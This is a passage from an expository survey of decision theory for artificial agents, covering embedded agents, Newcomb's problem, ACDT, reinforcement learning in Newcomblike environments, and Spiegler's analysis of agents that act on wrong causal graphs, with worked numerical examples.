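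Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each action, given its history, without modeling the environment. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except for occasional random actions. With a grain of truth, it too becomes nearly optimal. Kim and Lee cite an earlier theorem that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can match this guarantee. When rewards are between 0 and 1, for every such policy and any margin below 1/4, there is an environment in which the policy keeps falling short of the best possible value by more than that margin.

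### Agents with beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues return to a single joint model and accept the evidential reasoning that comes with it. Their embedded agent has beliefs about universes, each describing both the agent's policy and its environment. It updates these beliefs twice per cycle, first on its own action and then on the percept.

They considered do(a) but chose conditioning for two reasons. Conditioning lets an agent treat its own choice as evidence about other agents that reason similarly, which can support cooperation between copies of the same program. It also resembles how current foundation models work, since they estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow causal interventions.

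How far this agent differs from Self-AIXI depends on its prior. If the prior weight of every universe is a product,

w(policy, environment) = w(policy) · w(environment)

then the agent's actions carry no information about its environment, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that it behaves exactly like an agent with two separate models. A universal prior is never of this form. Two copies of a program take about half as many bits to describe as two different programs of similar complexity, so universes that contain agents like oneself get extra weight. The evidential link therefore comes from a preference for short descriptions, which the designer built in before there were any data.

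| Agent | Predicts its own actions | Treats its actions as evidence about the environment | Includes its own policy among its hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | No | No |
| Joint AIXI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-AIXI | Yes, in a separate model | No | Yes, with a reflective oracle |
| Embedded agent | Yes | Yes, unless its prior separates policy and environment | Yes, with a reflective oracle or a similar device |

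To avoid dividing by zero, Meulemans and colleagues require the model to give every action a nonzero probability after every history, which they call a "grain of uncertainty". Including one universe in which everything happens at random satisfies this requirement. But if that were the only remaining universe in which the agent takes the ten, the agent would expect taking it to have a random outcome.

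The problem of zero-probability actions also returns in the limit, as the agent becomes certain of its own policy. Meulemans and colleagues then use a "conditional completion" to define predictions for these actions. It takes a series of models that each leave some doubt about the policy, and finds the limit of their predictions as the doubt shrinks to zero. The result depends on the series. In one series, the agent takes the ten with probability 1/n and gets $10, while in another it takes the ten with the same probability but gets nothing. As n grows, both series approach the same model, in which the agent takes the five and gets $5, but the first values the ten at $10 and the second values it at zero. An agent with the second completion always takes the five and never sees anything that contradicts its beliefs.

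### What a joint model leaves out

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, work out exactly how much a joint model contains. They distinguish three models one could build from the same history. An environment model predicts observations for any sequence of future actions, and an agent model predicts actions for any sequence of future observations. A joint model predicts only the sequences that this agent and environment produce together. They define a canonical version of each, with the fewest states needed to predict as well as possible.

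In one example, an agent can either reset a hidden bit with a fair coin toss or leave it unchanged. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. If readings are right 80 percent of the time, a run of identical readings raises the probability that they are correct from 80 to 94 to 98 percent, and so on without end. The environment model needs a separate state for each of these beliefs, so it has infinitely many states. But the agent in the example follows a simple routine of resetting the bit, leaving it unchanged once or twice and resetting it again, so the joint model of agent and environment has five states.

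Baltieri and colleagues prove that a joint model determines the environment's responses to the actions the agent might actually take. They send every other query to a "sink", a state that returns only an error symbol. If the agent's policy is deterministic, only one action after each history gets a real answer. For an agent that always takes the five, a query about taking the ten goes to the sink, whereas ordinary conditioning would give 0/0.

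They think this matters for researchers who study the internal states of trained networks. A compact representation learned from an agent's own runs may describe only how the agent and its environment behave together, so it might not include how the environment would respond to actions the agent does not take.

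## Agents whose actions are predicted by others

An agent's choice can also be evidence about the world because someone else has already predicted it. For example, an interviewer might predict how an artificial security guard will act by reading its program before hiring it. Everitt and colleagues give everyday examples, such as employers judging whether an employee is trustworthy. They think predictions of AI systems could be even more accurate, because the predictor may have the source code.

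### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast this choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to one-box. The agent knows all this and that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time for either choice.

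The evidential rule conditions on the choice:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

The causal rule intervenes on the choice, which leaves the agent's belief about the opaque box unchanged. If p is its probability that the box is full, then

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under the causal rule, two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is. The evidential rule would favour one-boxing even if the predictor were right only 50.1 percent of the time. Philosophers have not settled the matter. In a 2009 survey cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4 percent favoured two-boxing and 21.3 percent favoured one-boxing.

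The causal rule recommends two-boxing only on a graph without an arrow from the choice to the prediction. With that arrow, intervening on the choice changes the prediction too, and the causal rule also gives expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Records of earlier players can't be used to tell which graph is correct, because the 99 percent match they would show between choices and predictions fits both an arrow from choice to prediction and a common cause of the two. Causal decision theorists leave the arrow out because the prediction came first.

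*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes many decision theorists for holding strong opinions about the best rule for this problem without specifying how to measure performance. It measures each rule by the expected utility that results from using it. If the predictor is right about 99 percent of the people who follow each rule, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. Causal decision theorists usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty would have received nothing by taking only that box.

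### What a learner finds in repeated play

An agent that plays many rounds can try to test the graph, for example by tossing a fair coin each round, taking one box on heads and both on tails, and then looking inside the opaque box. The results depend on whether the predictor can foresee each toss with 99 percent accuracy or knows only the agent's probability of one-boxing and fills the box with that probability.

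| What the predictor foresees | Box full after one-boxing | Box full after two-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result of the toss | 99% | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Only the probability | 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

If the predictor foresees the coin toss, a learner that treats its tosses as experiments will draw a causal arrow from its action to the box. Strictly, this inference is not justified, because a toss that the predictor can foresee does not remove confounding. But by using the arrow, the learner accurately forecasts its own future rounds and makes a lot of money.

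If the predictor knows only the probability, the coin is a sound experiment and the learner correctly finds no causal arrow from its action to the box. It concludes that taking both boxes earns an extra $1,000 and starts doing so every time. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, so the learner earns $1,000 a round instead of the $1,000,000 it would have earned by always one-boxing.

Whether the box is full depends on the learner's policy, which stayed the same throughout the trial. To discover this, the learner would have to vary its probability of one-boxing, for instance from 90 percent in one period to 10 percent in the next. The box would then be full about 90 percent of the time in the first period and 10 percent in the second. The learner has no reason to run this test if its designer has defined the action as the single move, but if the action is defined as the whole policy,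 the test is an ordinary trial of two actions.

### Letting evidence add arrows

Stuart Armstrong proposed a modified causal decision theory, ACDT, that lets an agent learn arrows of this kind. The initials stand for "(a)causal decision theory". The agent proceeds as follows:

1. Cut the arrows into the decision, as in ordinary causal reasoning, but keep any information they have already supplied.
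2. Add a possible arrow from the decision to every other variable.
3. Use experience to judge which of the resulting graphs predicts best.
4. Apply the causal rule to that graph.

In Newcomb's problem, evidence for the arrow can build up quickly if the agent has tried both one-boxing and two-boxing. If half the boxes have been full so far, a graph without the arrow gives each new result a probability of 0.5, while a graph with the arrow gives 0.99 to the result that fits a correct prediction. Ten correct predictions in a row therefore multiply the odds in favour of the arrow by 1.98¹⁰, or about 930. But if the agent has always two-boxed, the opaque box has almost always been empty, and a graph without the arrow in which the box is nearly always empty explains that equally well.

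The extra arrow also protects an agent from a losing bet. In one game, the agent names 0 or 1, wins 3 if its number differs from the predictor's, and loses 1 if they match. An ordinary causal agent names whichever number it thinks the predictor is less likely to have chosen, expects to gain at least 1, and loses 1 almost every time. An ACDT agent learns that the numbers nearly always match and stops playing.

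ACDT differs from the evidential rule. In one example, an honest predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000 and explaining that it sends such letters only when exactly one of two things is true: the recipient's house has termites, or the recipient will pay. Everyone who gets the letter and pays therefore has a house without termites, so an evidential agent pays because paying is evidence that its house has none. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. Across all houses, including those that got no letter, termites are equally common among people who would pay and people who would refuse. Armstrong expects an ACDT agent with enough experience of such letters to keep the arrow from its decision to the letter, drop the arrow from its decision to the termites, and refuse to pay.

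All of this takes experience, which an agent that meets a predictor only once doesn't have. It could watch other players, but ACDT has no built-in assumption that similar programs behave alike, so the agent must first learn that their results are evidence about its own. A designer could supply that assumption as a prior, and the agent would then one-box sooner, relying on something it had not observed.

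Causal decision theorists reply that the learned arrow is false, however well it predicts, because the predictor had already filled the box or left it empty. If an outsider the predictor had not foreseen forced a one-boxer to take both boxes, the million would still be there, whereas the arrow implies that it would probably be gone. ACDT does not specify what its arrows represent. That is a fair defence if the agent uses the graph only for its own choices, but the agent would draw wrong conclusions from the graph about what happens when others interfere.

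### Reinforcement learning and ratifiable policies

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what standard learning algorithms do when the environment responds to their policy. It extends the Markov decision process so that the next state and the reward can depend directly on the policy π as well as on the state and action. In its motivating example, a self-driving car drives either carefully or aggressively each day, chosen at random. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, and careful driving may look clearly better. Once everyone knows that the cars are always careful, however, people cut in front of them, so trips take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears.

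In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is worth 10, the transparent box is worth 5, and the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, the agent's probability of one-boxing. The average rewards are

One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

The policy as a whole: p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

For any given policy, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one. But the policy's average payoff rises with p, from 5 for an agent that always takes both boxes to 10 for one that always takes one.

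Bell and colleagues consider learners that estimate Q(s, a), as Q-learning does, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. Q-learning meets the accuracy condition if it keeps exploring, its learning rates are suitable, and the environment depends continuously on the policy.

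Only constant two-boxing is ratifiable in their Newcomb problem. A learner that starts with p = 0.9 finds that one-boxing yields 9 on average and two-boxing 14, so it shifts towards two-boxing. This lowers p and both averages, but two-boxing still yields 5 more. The learner therefore keeps shifting until it always two-boxes and gets only 5 a round, even though its estimates were accurate throughout.

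A learner that stops exploring could do better. Bell and colleagues show that it need only satisfy a weaker condition, which compares only the actions the policy continues to take. Any policy that always takes the same action satisfies this condition, including constant one-boxing. So a learner that stopped exploring early could keep earning 10, but only if it was one-boxing when it stopped.

The result depends on the predictor knowing only the probabilities. Bell and colleagues point out that if the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. A Q-learning agent would then learn averages like those in the top row of the table above and take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an older experiment in which unmodified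 learners facing a version of Newcomb's problem also came to choose the action with the highest expected utility. The paper treats causal decision theory as an alternative still to be explored.

Some learners never converge on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who knows the agent's policy, goes to the city where he expects to find it. Escaping scores 10 and meeting him scores 0. Choosing each city half the time is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. But a learner that takes whichever action looks best, apart from random moves that become rarer over time, never mixes the two evenly, so it can't converge. Bell and colleagues prove that every environment that responds continuously to the policy has a ratifiable policy, but they also construct such an environment where even a learner that mixes its actions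 more smoothly almost surely fails to reach that policy. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, with losses ten times as bad as wins are good, learners cycled between the moves, and the cycles kept getting longer.

One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier studies usually found that learners of this kind converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility, which in Newcomb's problem is one-boxing. It is still unclear how practical this is for large systems, since there are far more policies than actions.

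### Decisions in sequence

The choice between actions and policies also matters to an agent that plans several steps ahead with a model it already has. Everitt and colleagues extend both decision theories to this case. Their agent's model μ contains a hidden state s, which may affect both what the agent does and what it observes:

μ(s, history) = μ(s) · Π_i μ(a_i | s, earlier history) · μ(e_i | s, earlier history, a_i)

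Here a_i is the action and e_i the percept in cycle i. The model must give every action a nonzero probability to avoid the 0/0 that arises in the five-and-ten problem.

They find two natural ways to extend the evidential rule. When the agent predicts the next percept, it can condition on its next action alone or on its whole remaining policy. The causal rule has only one natural extension, because intervening on the next action alone gives the same prediction as intervening on all remaining actions. Intervening on later actions provides no evidence about the hidden state, and those actions come too late to affect the next percept.

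One of their examples, the toxoplasmosis problem, shows how the two evidential versions can recommend different actions. A parasite makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. Someone hands the agent a kitten, which is pleasant to pet. In the single-step problem, the evidential rule recommends not petting it, because petting is a sign of infection, while the causal rule recommends petting it, because petting doesn't cause infection.

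Now spread the problem over two days. Five percent of agents have the parasite. Today it will give them a fever that costs 10, unless they take a pill that costs 1. By tomorrow, when the kitten arrives, the illness is over. Of the infected, 80 percent will pet the kitten, compared with 20 percent of the others. Tomorrow the agent will have no reason to avoid petting, under any of the rules, because nothing bad remains for it to be evidence of. The pill is a different matter:

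| Rule | Chance of infection used today | Expected cost of fever without the pill | Takes the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, next action only | 5% | 0.5 | No |
| Evidential, whole policy | 17.4% | 1.74 | Yes |
| Causal | 5% | 0.5 | No |

Today, the policy version conditions on the petting it plans for tomorrow, which gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19) = 0.174. It would get better news by planning not to pet the kitten, but it would abandon that plan tomorrow. Everitt and colleagues avoid this inconsistency by giving the agent a fixed lifetime and computing its choices recursively, so that it doesn't count on actions it won't take. All three rules use the same model and data.

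### Spohn's case for one-boxing

Wolfgang Spohn defended two-boxing from 1976 until he changed his mind. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that even a causal decision theorist should take one box, provided the causal graph includes the agent's own decision. He separates the decision, a state of mind that ends in an intention, from the act of picking up the boxes.

The philosopher Ellery Eells had already separated the decision from the act in 1982, and still favoured taking both boxes. In Eells's graph, an unknown trait causes both the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes the act. An agent that knows what it has decided learns nothing more about the trait from its act. The act is therefore no longer evidence about what the opaque box contains, and taking both boxes is better.

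Spohn removes the unknown trait and makes the decision the common cause of the act and the prediction. Deciding to one-box then makes a full box more likely, so the ordinary causal rule recommends it. If we leave the decision out of the graph, the act and the prediction are still correlated, and Spohn represents this correlation with a "shadow arrow" from the act to the earlier prediction. He agrees that nothing causes its own past; the arrow stands in for the omitted common cause.

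He finds the idea easier to accept in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and a scanner detects whether you intend to drink it. By noon you have either won the money or not, so you have no reason to drink. But if you can decide before midnight to drink, and rule out reconsidering, that decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness.

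Spohn does not extend this to every correlation. If a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking is harmless, he would recommend smoking to a person who has the desire. He would advise against it only if the desire itself caused the cancer by some other route.

One objection to Spohn's account is that someone who first hears about the boxes while standing in front of them must decide after the prediction. Spohn answers that a rational agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discovers this by deliberating, much as most people believe that no polar bears live in Africa without ever having considered the question. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. Such a prior commitment seems less strange in a program, whose code may have fixed its response to the boxes before the predictor read the code.

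### Intervention as one more variable

Some evidential decision theorists think causal structure adds nothing to probability once the model has enough variables. One participant in the online discussion *what is causality to an evidential decision theorist* argues that causality, at least for decisions, is nothing more than a complex set of statistical relationships. A critic there objects that causal and statistical diagrams are fundamentally different kinds of object.

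Newcomb's problem shows how such a reduction could work. Add a variable for who sets the choice: the player in the ordinary way, or an outsider's device that the predictor cannot foresee. Then

P(full | one box, player) = 0.99

P(full | both boxes, player) = 0.01

P(full | one box, device) = P(full | both boxes, device) = p

Conditioning on "one box, device" now replaces do(one box), so the agent needs no separate operator. The new variable turns a causal claim into a claim about probabilities, like the regime indicator that some statisticians use. The agent could estimate those probabilities from records of rounds with the device. Without such records, it has to assume that the device has no connection with the box except through the choice, which is itself a causal assumption. Vassend rejects the reduction more generally, arguing that in some common situations even sophisticated versions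 of the evidential rule cannot adequately represent the causal information that a rational choice requires.

Even a successful reduction leaves the agent to decide which line describes its own choice. For Glymour and Meek, as *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* reports, this is all that divides the two camps. An agent may be unsure whether its act counts as an intervention. If it gives this probability r, and simply averages the two cases, one-boxing is better by

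(1 − r) × $980,000 − $1,000

so it should take both boxes only if it is at least 99.9 percent sure that it is intervening. Whether a simple average is the right way to treat this doubt is itself open to dispute.

Experiments could settle several disagreements between the two sides. Repeated play would show whether the predictor foresees coin tosses or only probabilities, and rounds with the device would show whether the box responds to the act alone. Experimenters could also persuade some players to change their minds before the prediction. Forecasts that followed the new decisions would support Spohn's graph, while forecasts that kept tracking some older trait would support Eells's.

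A causal decision theorist and an evidential one could accept all these results and still disagree about what to do. The causal theorist holds that deliberating means treating one's act as set from outside, so the line for the device applies. The evidential theorist counts the agent among the players whose choices the predictor gets right 99 percent of the time. More rounds would not change either view, because the two already agree on every frequency. For a program, even the choice between Spohn's graph and Eells's may depend on whether we define the code that the predictor read as the decision itself or as an earlier cause of it.

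## How a wrong causal model changes what an agent does

An agent can have accurate records and a sensible rule of choice and still choose badly because its causal graph is wrong. The economist Ran Spiegler has worked out what such agents do. Spiegler (2016), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, gives the agent a graph G and lets it estimate the strength of each arrow from the true long-run frequencies P. Its beliefs are then

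P_G(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π_i P(x_i | parents of x_i in G)

This is the usual product for a causal graph, except that G may not be the true graph. Each factor on the right is correct, but the error comes from multiplying them as if no other dependencies existed.

### Missing and invented effects

An agent whose causal graph omits one effect of its action will misjudge the action's overall effect. In *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality*, Spiegler (2021) gives the example of a health authority deciding how strictly to respond to an outbreak. People become less careful when the rules are strict, but the authority assumes that their carefulness varies independently of the rules.

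Suppose the ideal strictness equals the resulting severity, and the outbreak would be 60 points worse than average without any rules. Each point of strictness directly removes 0.5 points of severity but adds back 0.25 through carelessness. The best strictness is 48, because 60 − 0.25 × 48 = 48. The authority ignores the carelessness, so it chooses 40, expecting a severity of 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40, but the actual severity is 50. Designers sometimes delete an arrow like this deliberately to stop an agent from exploiting an effect, but here the omission is a mistake.

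The missing arrow need not start at the agent's action. Spiegler's 2014 working paper of the same title as the 2016 article recasts a well-known bargaining problem in these terms. Suppose an object is worth between $0 and $1,000 to its seller, with all values equally likely, and $100 more than that to the buyer. The seller accepts any bid that covers the object's value to them. A bid of b therefore succeeds with probability b/1,000 and buys objects worth only b/2 to their sellers on average, so the buyer's expected profit is

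(b / 1,000) × (b/2 + 100 − b)

The best bid is $100, which earns $5 a round. A buyer whose causal graph has no arrow from the object's value to the seller's asking price expects to get an average object, worth $600 to it. It bids $300 and expects to make $90 a round, but loses $15 a round.

Invented effects do less damage. Spiegler notes that adding arrows to the true graph never biases the agent's beliefs, because the agent estimates the strength of each added arrow and finds it is zero. But the agent needs enough data to do this. Suppose people are healthy half the time with or without a pill, and an agent compares ten days with the pill to ten days without. In about 6 percent of such comparisons, the pill will appear to raise the chance of good health by at least 40 percentage points.

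An invented arrow is more dangerous when it displaces a true one. In the lawn example, the arrow from the sprinkler to the month misled the agent because it replaced the true arrow from the month to the sprinkler. The working paper describes a similar "illusion of control", in which the agent sees a signal that influences both its action and the outcome, but in its graph only the action causes the outcome. For example, a shop's agent that sends reminders on paydays might credit them with purchases that people make because they have just been paid.

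### The Dieter's Dilemma

Spiegler's best-known example is about a reversed arrow. A dietary supplement hides a symptom of a disease but does nothing to the disease itself. The true graph is

supplement → symptom ← disease

but the agent believes

supplement → symptom → disease

The agent cares only about the disease and the cost of the supplement. Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, works through a version in which the agent is ill half the time, whatever it does. The symptom appears whenever the agent is ill and has not taken the supplement, and at no other time. If the agent has taken the supplement in a share r of past periods, its record looks like this:

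| Supplement | Health | Symptom | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken | Healthy | No | r/2 |
| Taken | Ill | No | r/2 |
| Not taken | Healthy | No | (1 − r)/2 |
| Not taken | Ill | Yes | (1 − r)/2 |

The agent reads two relationships from this record, one for each arrow in its graph. The supplement always prevents the symptom, which otherwise appears half the time. And the symptom goes with illness, since P(healthy | symptom) = 0 and

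P(healthy | no symptom) = (1/2) / ((1 + r)/2) = 1/(1 + r)

Joining the two, it predicts

P_G(healthy | do(supplement)) = 1/(1 + r)

P_G(healthy | do(no supplement)) = 1/2 × 1/(1 + r) + 1/2 × 0 = 1/(2(1 + r))

The perceived benefit of the supplement is the difference, 1/(2(1 + r)), although the true benefit is zero.

This perceived benefit falls from 1/2 for an agent that never takes the supplement to 1/4 for one that nearly always does. More use means more periods in which the agent is ill without the symptom, so the absence of the symptom becomes a weaker sign of health. If the supplement costs a fraction k of the harm of the disease, the agent wants to take it more often while the perceived benefit is above k and less often while it is below. The two are equal when

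r = 1/(2k) − 1

At a cost of 1/3, the agent ends up buying the supplement half the time. It then believes that it is healthy two thirds of the time with the supplement and one third of the time without, and it spends an average of 1/6 per period on something useless. It never buys the supplement if the cost is above 1/2, and always buys it if the cost is below 1/4. The waste is greatest at a cost of 1/4, where an agent that always buys the supplement loses 1/4 per period, half of the 1/2 it would average by doing nothing.

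Use also depends on how reliable the symptom is. At a cost of 1/3, use falls to about 28 percent if only 90 percent of untreated illnesses produce the symptom, and to zero if only 80 percent do.

The working paper applies the same arithmetic to a government that believes public debt slows growth, when in fact low growth raises debt. Growth is high half the time whatever the government does, and debt is high only when spending is high and growth is low. If the government values high growth three times as much as its spending programmes, it cuts spending half the time to raise growth, even though the cuts have no effect on growth.

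More exploration would have helped the lawn agent that underestimated its sprinkler, but it would not help the dieter. The dieter takes both actions regularly, and its choices are unrelated to the disease, so its record is as good as a randomised trial. It uses the causal rule correctly and does not treat its own choice as evidence about its health. It goes wrong because its graph has no direct link between the supplement and the disease, so it never checks its record for how the two are related.

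### Personal equilibrium

Spiegler calls a pattern of choice like the dieter's a personal equilibrium. The agent's behaviour produces data, the agent fits its graph to the data, and every action it takes with positive probability is among the best according to the fitted graph. An agent with the true graph could calculate the best action, but the dieter can't, because which action looks best depends on how often the dieter has taken it before.

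An agent that always took the supplement would never see the symptom, so P(healthy | symptom) would be undefined, much like the value of taking the ten-dollar bill in the five-and-ten problem. Spiegler therefore assumes that the agent occasionally slips, taking each inferior action with a tiny probability, and defines the equilibrium as the limit as that probability goes to zero. A personal equilibrium defined this way always exists, though the agent may have to randomize among its actions. Ambuehl and colleagues say that a dieter who always takes the supplement sees no correlation between symptom and disease and then cuts back. But if slips are rare and the supplement always masks the symptom, the few symptoms that appear still always accompany illness, so the perceived benefit is 1/4 and the dieter keeps taking the supplement if it is cheap enough.

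How an agent gets to the equilibrium depends on how it learns. Suppose the supplement costs 1/3. If a program refits its graph to its whole record every period and takes the action that looks better, the share of periods with the supplement converges to one half. If it refits only to its latest batch of data, it alternates between batches with and without the supplement, apart from slips. After a batch without the supplement, the supplement seems to be worth 1/2, which is more than it costs, so the program starts taking it. After the next batch, it seems to be worth only 1/4, so the program stops.

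The ratifiable policies that Q-learning can settle on in Newcomb's problem are circular in a similar way, but that learner's estimates are accurate for the policy it follows. The dieter's estimates are wrong even for its own policy, because it is healthy half the time whether or not it takes the supplement.

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) defines a concept that includes personal equilibrium as a special case. Each agent starts with a set of possible models, all of which may be false. Its beliefs settle on the model closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence to the distribution that actual behaviour generates, and its actions are best according to that model. For the dieter, the models are all the distributions that fit the chain from supplement to symptom to disease, and the fitted P_G is the closest of them. Berk-Nash equilibrium also covers errors that no graph can represent,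 such as having the right arrows but fitting a straight line to an effect that levels off. It also applies to several agents who respond to one another.

### When a wrong graph does no harm

Many wrong graphs lead to the right choice anyway. Spiegler's condition for this uses the idea of an ancestral clique, which is a set of variables that the graph links directly to one another and that includes all the causes the graph gives for any of its members. Ambuehl and colleagues state the result as follows. Suppose the agent acts on one variable and cares about certain outcomes. It will perceive the relationship between them correctly, whatever the true distribution, if and only if two things hold:

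- The action and those outcomes form an ancestral clique in the agent's graph or in one that is Markov equivalent to it.
- The agent observes nothing before it acts.

The graph supplement → disease → symptom meets the condition, even though it wrongly includes an effect of the supplement on the disease and omits the supplement's direct effect on the symptom. It links the supplement directly to the disease and gives the disease no other cause. An agent with this graph estimates P(healthy | supplement) directly, finds that the probability of being healthy is 1/2 with or without the supplement, and does not buy it. The dieter's chain does not meet the condition, because neither it nor any Markov equivalent graph links the supplement directly to the disease.

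The condition works because the agent can list the members of an ancestral clique first when it multiplies out its beliefs. Each member has all the earlier ones as parents, so the product for the clique is the chain rule of probability, which holds for every distribution. Errors elsewhere in the graph affect only variables that the agent doesn't care about.

Requiring the agent to observe nothing before it acts keeps its own actions from being confounded. This would not have protected the lawn agent, because its records came from the caretaker. A graph with a single arrow from sprinkler to grass passes the clique test, but an agent that fits this graph to those records would still prefer to leave the sprinkler off.

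When a graph fails the condition, the error can be large. Ambuehl and colleagues report work by Eliaz and others on a chain of three normally distributed variables, such as salt, blood pressure and lifespan. A researcher who fits the chain infers that the correlation between salt and lifespan is the product of the other two correlations. Suppose salt and lifespan are in fact uncorrelated. The squares of the other two correlations can then add up to at most 1, so their product can be as high as 0.5, when each is about 0.71. With longer chains, the inferred correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1.

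A different condition determines whether the agent's behaviour feeds back into its beliefs. There is no feedback if every variable that the graph does not treat as a direct effect of the action is independent of the action, given the causes the graph assigns to that variable. The buyer who bids $300 meets this condition, since its bids do not affect what objects are worth. Its beliefs are wrong but stable, and an outsider could predict its bid by simple maximisation. The dieter fails the condition, because among people without the symptom, those who took the supplement are more likely to be ill.

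### Reversed arrows with and without an effect

One would expect a reversed arrow to do more harm to an agent whose actions affect the variables concerned than to one who merely watches them. Spiegler's 2021 paper has a case where the opposite is true. A forecaster observes money growth θ and announces a forecast a of inflation x, which it wants to be as accurate as possible. Employment y depends on inflation, but the forecaster thinks employment is an independent cause of inflation. With everything measured as a deviation from its average, the true relationships are

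x = θ + ε

y = x − λ · a + η

where ε and η are independent noise. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which expecting inflation cancels its effect on employment. The correct forecast is a = θ, whatever λ is.

Suppose both kinds of noise are normally distributed with the same variance. In the forecaster's records, money growth and employment are then equally good guides to inflation, so it finds that

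E(x | θ, a, y) = ½ · θ + ½ · (y + λ · a)

It has to make the forecast before it knows employment. Because it believes employment is independent of money growth and of its own forecast, it fills in the average, which is zero. Its forecast must therefore satisfy

a = ½ · θ + ½ · λ · a

If the forecast has no effect on employment, λ is 0 and the solution is a = θ/2. When money growth is 4 points above average, the forecaster predicts 2 points of extra inflation, but the actual increase averages 4. If the forecast fully offsets the effect of inflation, λ is 1 and the solution is a = θ. The forecaster then correctly predicts 4 points, even though its graph is just as wrong.

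In the second case, employment depends only on the gap between inflation and the forecast, plus noise. When the forecast is right, that gap doesn't depend on money growth, so the forecaster's false graph correctly implies that employment is independent of money growth. In the first case, employment rises with inflation and therefore with money growth, so treating employment as independent of money growth makes the forecast respond too little to money growth.

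The protection is complete only at λ = 1. At λ = ½, the forecaster predicts about 2.7 points instead of 4. Having an effect also does not protect agents in general. The dieter is misled because its supplement has a strong effect on the symptom. In the health authority's case, where the model omits an effect but reverses no arrow, a stronger effect on people's carefulness makes the error worse.

Spiegler also considers a forecaster whose causal model reverses the arrow between inflation and employment but correctly includes the forecast's effect on employment. In this case, the reversal does no harm. He attributes some of this robustness to the assumption that all variables are normally distributed, and expects the same errors to do more harm without it.

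### Bad control variables

People often estimate an action's effect by comparing cases that match on certain other variables, called controls. Spiegler (2023), in *Behavioral Causal Inference*, asks how much an agent can lose by using the wrong ones. Leaving out a confounder is the familiar mistake, but controlling for too much can also mislead. Suppose the true graph is

action ← x₁ → x₂ ← x₃ → outcome

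The action has no effect on the outcome and is uncorrelated with it. But x₁ and x₃ are generally correlated among cases with the same x₂, as reminders and paydays are among customers who visited the shop. An agent that controls for x₂ can therefore find an effect that doesn't exist.

In Spiegler's main model, agents can take an action that has a cost c and no effect on the outcome. If the records come from somebody else, the loss can be as large as c. For example, the predecessor may have acted exactly when some variable x was 1, and the outcome may have occurred in exactly those cases too. An agent that ignores x will then conclude that the action always works and take it every time, losing c each time.

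The losses can disappear if the agents generate the records themselves. Suppose some agents see x before acting and control for it, while the rest neither see it nor have data on it. The first group correctly finds that the action has no effect, so it never incurs the losses. The second group can't base its actions on x because it doesn't see x. No agent's action then depends on x, so the misleading correlation disappears and the second group stops incurring losses too.

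Something similar would happen to the lawn agent if it replaced the caretaker's log with its own records. It would leave the sprinkler off at first, find the grass wet less often than the log had suggested for either on or off, and then switch the sprinkler on.

But agents that see different things can sustain each other's errors. Spiegler imagines a company that is profitable only when both its finances and its technology are good. An executive decides whether to adopt a costly, useless strategy based on an analyst's advice. The analyst, who is equally likely to specialize in finance or technology, looks only at their own factor and recommends the strategy when that factor is good.

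Suppose each factor is good half the time, independently of the other. Among the cases with good finances, the finance specialist will find these records:

| Technology | Strategy adopted | Share of cases | Profitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Always, whichever specialist advises | 1/2 | Yes |
| Bad | Only if the finance specialist advises | 1/4 | No |
| Bad | Not if the technology specialist advises | 1/4 | No |

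Two thirds of the companies that adopted the strategy made a profit, and none of the others did. The finance specialist concludes that the strategy raises the chance of profit by 2/3 and recommends adopting it if it costs less than that. The technology specialist makes the same mistake with the roles reversed. Spiegler proves that if both factors are almost always good, the executive can end up paying for the strategy almost every time, as if the agents had no influence on their own data.

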